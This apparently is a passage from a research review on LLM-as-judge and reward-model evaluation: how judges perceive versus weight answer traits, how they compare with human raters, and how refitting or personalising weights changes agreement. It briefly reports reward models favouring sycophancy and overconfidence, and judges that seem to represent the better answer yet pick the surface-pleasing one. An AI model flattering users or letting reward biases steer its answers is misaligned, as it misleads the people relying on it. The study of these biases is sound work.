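Known biases should stay on the list after developers try to fix them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found new biases toward the styles of particular models, so researchers would need to repeat the SAE search as new models change the style of answers.

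## How judges and people weigh the same traits

Two judges may prefer different answers because they notice different traits or because they weigh the same traits differently. Cao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in JudgeProfile, published in September 2026. They found that judges often agree about which answer is more detailed or more direct even when they disagree about which is better, but that they give these traits different weights. This affects how to correct a judge that favours formal writing too much, which may only need a different weight for formality rather than the better training required when a judge can't recognise it.

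### Agreement about traits

The study used 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. For each pair, 21 judges chose the better answer and separately reported which answer had more of each of 87 traits, such as formality, empathy and factual accuracy. Each judge answered every trait question twice, with the order of the two answers swapped, which took 182.7 million calls. A trait comparison counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

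Cao and colleagues left two small models out of the main analysis because they picked the second answer about 80% of the time, regardless of which answer came second. Any two of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of trait comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

In one pair, a user asked for the best home workout. Answer A explained that this depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer, while answer B listed exercises. Eight judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently about insight found A more insightful.

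The 85.9% agreement comes mostly from comparisons where the answers clearly differed. When two judges disagreed about the winner, both gave a consistent answer on only 22% of the trait comparisons. Counting each judge's first answer, consistent or not, lowers agreement to 69.5%. Counting only consistent answers also makes traits look easier to agree on than winners, because the judges chose an overall winner only once. When Cao and colleagues used a single answer for both, the judges agreed on 76.5% of trait comparisons and 76.7% of winners. So the study doesn't show that judges generally agree more about traits than about which answer is better.

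Agreement also varied between traits. The table covers all 21 judges. Its last column shows how strongly each trait predicts the judges' overall choices. A value of 1 is the average for the 87 traits.

| Trait | Agreement when winners differ | Comparisons with two consistent judges | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% | 5.4 |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% | 3.9 |
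| Refusal | 86.5% | 6.9% | 1.7 |
| Empathy | 87.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% | 0.8 |
| Formality | 83.6% | 18.8% | 0.7 |
| Level of detail | 92.5% | 44.1% | 0.6 |

Judges that chose the same winner agreed on factual accuracy 86.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for judges that chose different winners. For verbosity, the two figures were almost the same. So some judges may choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is accurate, not because they value accuracy differently. Whatever makes a judge prefer an answer may also make it rate that answer as more accurate. But on refusals, empathy, detail and formality, where researchers have reported differences between judges and people, judges that choose different winners still mostly agree about which answer has more of the trait.

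### How much weight each trait gets

To estimate how much each trait counts for judge $j$, Cao and colleagues used the same kind of regression as Li and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena votes, but with the judge's own readings of the traits:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\left(b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_{jk}\, d_{jk}\right)$$

Here $d_{jk}$ is +1 if the judge consistently finds more of trait $k$ in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_{jk}$ is how much the trait counts, and $b_j$ is any general lean toward A or B.

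Suppose two judges agree that A is more concise and B is more detailed, and that the answers are otherwise alike. One judge gives conciseness a weight of 0.9 and detail a weight of 0.4, so with no general lean it chooses A with probability σ(0.9 − 0.4), or 62%. The other reverses the weights and chooses A 38% of the time.

Estimated weights contain some error, so two judges' weights would differ slightly even if their true priorities were identical. To measure this error, Cao and colleagues split the data into two halves, fitted a judge's weights separately on each half and calculated the correlation $r$ between the two sets. Each half has fewer pairs than the full dataset, so they adjusted the result with the Spearman–Brown formula:

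$$\text{split-half reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

For Gemma-3-27B, a correlation of 0.837 corresponds to a reliability of 0.911, which was the lowest of the 19 judges; the highest was 0.986. The average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.609. In a simulation where all judges had the same true weights, it was 0.944, so estimation error can't explain most of the disagreement between judges.

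Differences in how the judges read the traits don't explain it either. When the researchers fitted every judge's weights to the same trait readings, taken from the majority of judges, the average correlation was 0.575.

Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than a correct final answer. On the shared readings, its weight for empathy is 0.29, which by itself would give the more empathetic answer a 57% chance of winning. Empathy is among the three largest positive weights for five of the 19 judges, but not for the newer Gemma-4-31B, whose largest is for following instructions. One judge's preference for empathy is therefore weak evidence that another judge shares it, even if both come from the same company.

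But differences in weights are only part of the explanation. The regression predicted a judge's choices with 82.2% accuracy, which fell to 79.9% when the researchers used another judge's weights and to 73.9% when they used another judge's trait readings. The researchers warn that the two substitutions are not equally large changes, so the figures don't show which factor matters more, but they do suggest that judges' readings differ enough to affect their choices.

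The weights could also mislead if judges don't simply add traits together. For example, a judge might value formality only when an answer is accurate. *Learning What Evaluators Value* proves that when preferences are more complex than a weighted sum and the data are unbalanced, a linear model can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance.

### The same comparison with people

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 21 pairs of answers that had divided the models, plus two control pairs. For each pair, the participants chose the better answer, then answered two or three questions about traits. On the 21 divisive pairs, two participants agreed about the traits 92.8% of the time but about the better answer only 57.6%.

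These figures show that people can agree on traits and still choose different winners, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose pairs whose differences were easy to see, and asked about only a few traits for each. Participants chose a winner first, which may have affected their later answers. The pattern reversed on the two controls, where participants all agreed about the winner but agreement about the traits was 84.7%.

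In Case 23, a user asked a model to complete a rhyme that began "Off with your" and continued "Dance Till your". Answer A gave a caveat that the rhyme was unfamiliar, suggested "Off with your hat, Dance till your feet feel flat", and added another caveat. Answer B was just "Off with your shoes, Dance till you lose!"

All seven people found that B was more direct and A contained more reservations, but five preferred B and two preferred A. Of the 21 pairs of people, 10 agreed on B and one agreed on A, so only 11 pairs (52%) agreed on the winner, even though everyone agreed about both traits. The models were also divided, with 13 for B and eight for A.

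The two people who chose A may have valued its caution. They may instead have preferred A because its rhyme keeps the user's words "Dance till your", while B changes "your" to "you". Neither trait question would capture this reason.

Researchers also drew up the full set of 87 traits in advance. It is broader than the usual bias lists because it includes refusals, empathy and formality, but it omits spirituality and recommending a lawsuit. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 consistent trait readings in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed about at least one trait. This could be because the judges weight the traits differently, but it could also be due to random variation or traits missing from the list. Researchers could fill some of the gaps in the list by adding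 traits found with a sparse autoencoder.

In a small comparison using the 23 pairs, the majority of people and the majority of models agreed on 54 of the 55 trait questions. But on the divisive pairs where people had a majority, they chose the same winner in only 11 of 20. This is consistent with people and judges seeing similar things but weighing them differently. However, many of the votes were close, and changing one or two could have reversed a majority.

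Peer review provides larger-scale evidence that people weigh criteria differently. *Learning What Evaluators Value* used reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, to estimate how reviewers as a group turn their scores on three criteria into an overall rating. Under a simplified model of the review process, replacing each reviewer's overall rating with the one the group's rule implies would change nearly 16% of paper decisions. Some of that difference may come from noise or from qualities the three criteria don't cover.

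### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

People don't always agree about individual traits either. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) asked 94 users to rate how helpful answers were and how well they protected privacy in 90 scenarios involving private information. The users agreed little with one another about identical answers. Five language-model judges agreed closely with one another, but each correlated only weakly with the users.

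Judging whether an answer protects privacy well enough depends partly on values, unlike judging whether it is shorter or more direct. That may be one reason these users disagreed about traits more than Cao and colleagues' participants did.

No judge can fully match users who disagree with one another, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. If two users' ratings have a correlation of $r$, even a judge that perfectly reproduced the average rating could have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{r}$ with a single user, or 0.45 if $r$ were 0.2. However, someone who saw only the judges' ratings would wrongly conclude that these answers were easy to evaluate.

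Judges can agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs and worse in the other 30. Five judges that always choose the longer answer will agree on every pair and be wrong on 30. A sixth judge with the same habit would raise confidence in the verdicts without making them more accurate.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. On that part, the judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, even with results averaged over both answer orders. Guessing would have scored 50%, and always choosing the shorter answer 79.9%. On the easy part, the median judge scored 89%.

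A majority vote among such judges can be less accurate than a single judge. If five judges are each right 45.6% of the time and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right 42% of the time.

The judges' internal activations contained more information than their verdicts. A small classifier trained on these activations and the human labels reached 84.6%. This fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. So a judge may represent which answer is better and still choose the other one. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that this result doesn't show that the judge used the information.

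The classifier recovered much less for ordinary preferences. On Arena votes, it reached 63.1%, compared with 61.6% for the judges' own verdicts averaged over both orders. The judges' disagreement with Arena voters therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from failing to use information they have.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges disagree on a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can't tell whether a shared verdict is good without the correct answer or human ratings. In the Arena team's analysis, voters often disagreed even when twelve models gave the same verdict.

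### Refitting a judge's weights

If a judge recognises traits but weighs them differently from a group of raters, a developer can keep its trait readings and replace its weights. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues fitted 87 new weights to the reference labels on three quarters of the pairs. They then used these weights and the judge's trait readings to calculate verdicts for the remaining pairs, ignoring the judge's own overall verdicts. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

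Nearly a third of that gain came from the RM-Bench pairs. The plain answer was always the good one there, so readings of length and formatting nearly gave away the label. Agreement on RM-Bench rose from 65% to 94%. Without it, the average gain was 4.0 points. Results for other datasets varied widely:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | AI | 64.5% | 75.1% |
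| SHP | Reddit votes | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Arena | Public votes | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| JudgeBench | Correct answers | 73.2% | 70.9% |

Reweighting can make a good judge worse when answers have to be correct. On JudgeBench, Kimi K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%, probably because its overall verdict reflected detailed checking that 87 simple comparisons can't reproduce.

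For four judges, the researchers also compared reweighting with two common alternatives. Fine-tuning trained the judge on the labels with LoRA, which updates a small number of added parameters. Rubric prompting listed six important traits in the judge's instructions and left their weighting to the judge. The table shows percentage agreement with the labels.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
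|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric with six traits | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting with the same six traits | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

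Reweighting did better when labels were scarce, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges when all the labels were used. That makes sense because fine-tuning can change how a judge reads the answers, or how traits interact, while reweighting can't. The researchers ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The main drawback of reweighting is the number of calls each comparison takes. A judge can choose a winner in one call, but needs 174 to compare two answers on 87 traits in both orders. Using only six traits took 12 calls and gave nearly the same agreement, although the researchers had used all 87 to choose the six.

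Rubrics give a developer less control over the weights. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric improved agreement with the labels but moved the weights inferred from the model's verdicts further from the target. A judge can follow an instruction to consider empathy and still give it too much weight.

All these methods move a judge toward the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. Refitting to Nectar moves it toward another model's preferences, and refitting to SHP moves it toward those of Reddit voters. A judge refitted to Arena votes would probably learn to penalise justified refusals, as Movva and colleagues' reward model did. Agreement with the labels rises in each case, whether or not they are a good standard, so a developer has to decide whose preferences the judge should match before refitting it.

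### Modelling individual raters

A single set of weights also can't represent raters who disagree, so some researchers try to predict each person's choices separately. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments of pairs of HH-RLHF answers from 32 trained annotators for *PERSONAJUDGE*. Annotators could prefer either answer or neither. The researchers showed a model up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, then asked it to predict how that person would judge new pairs.

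Accuracy was up to 9.9 points higher than for the same kind of model without the examples. This was the best result from many combinations of model and data, so a typical gain would be smaller. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations helped most, while records of how they had used the interface often made predictions worse. Predictions were less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with the consensus, the people an ordinary judge is most likely to misrepresent.

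Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found much smaller gains from personal information. They analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants, who differed consistently in how much weight they gave to concrete features, especially length. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those weights well. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants together improved them by 1.11 points.

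The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. Chen and colleagues started from a model that had already learned what participants had in common, while the annotation study started from a model with no examples. Part of the annotation study's gain may therefore come from learning how annotators in general judge these answers, such as how often they choose neither. Its annotators also gave explanations and more judgments per person.

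Asking people what they value helps only if the question is specific. PRISM participants had rated the importance of seven broad qualities, such as being factual or creative, but these ratings didn't predict how much weight a participant gave to length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. A developer who wants a judge to match a particular user would therefore learn more from that user's request for shorter answers than from a high importance rating for helpfulness.
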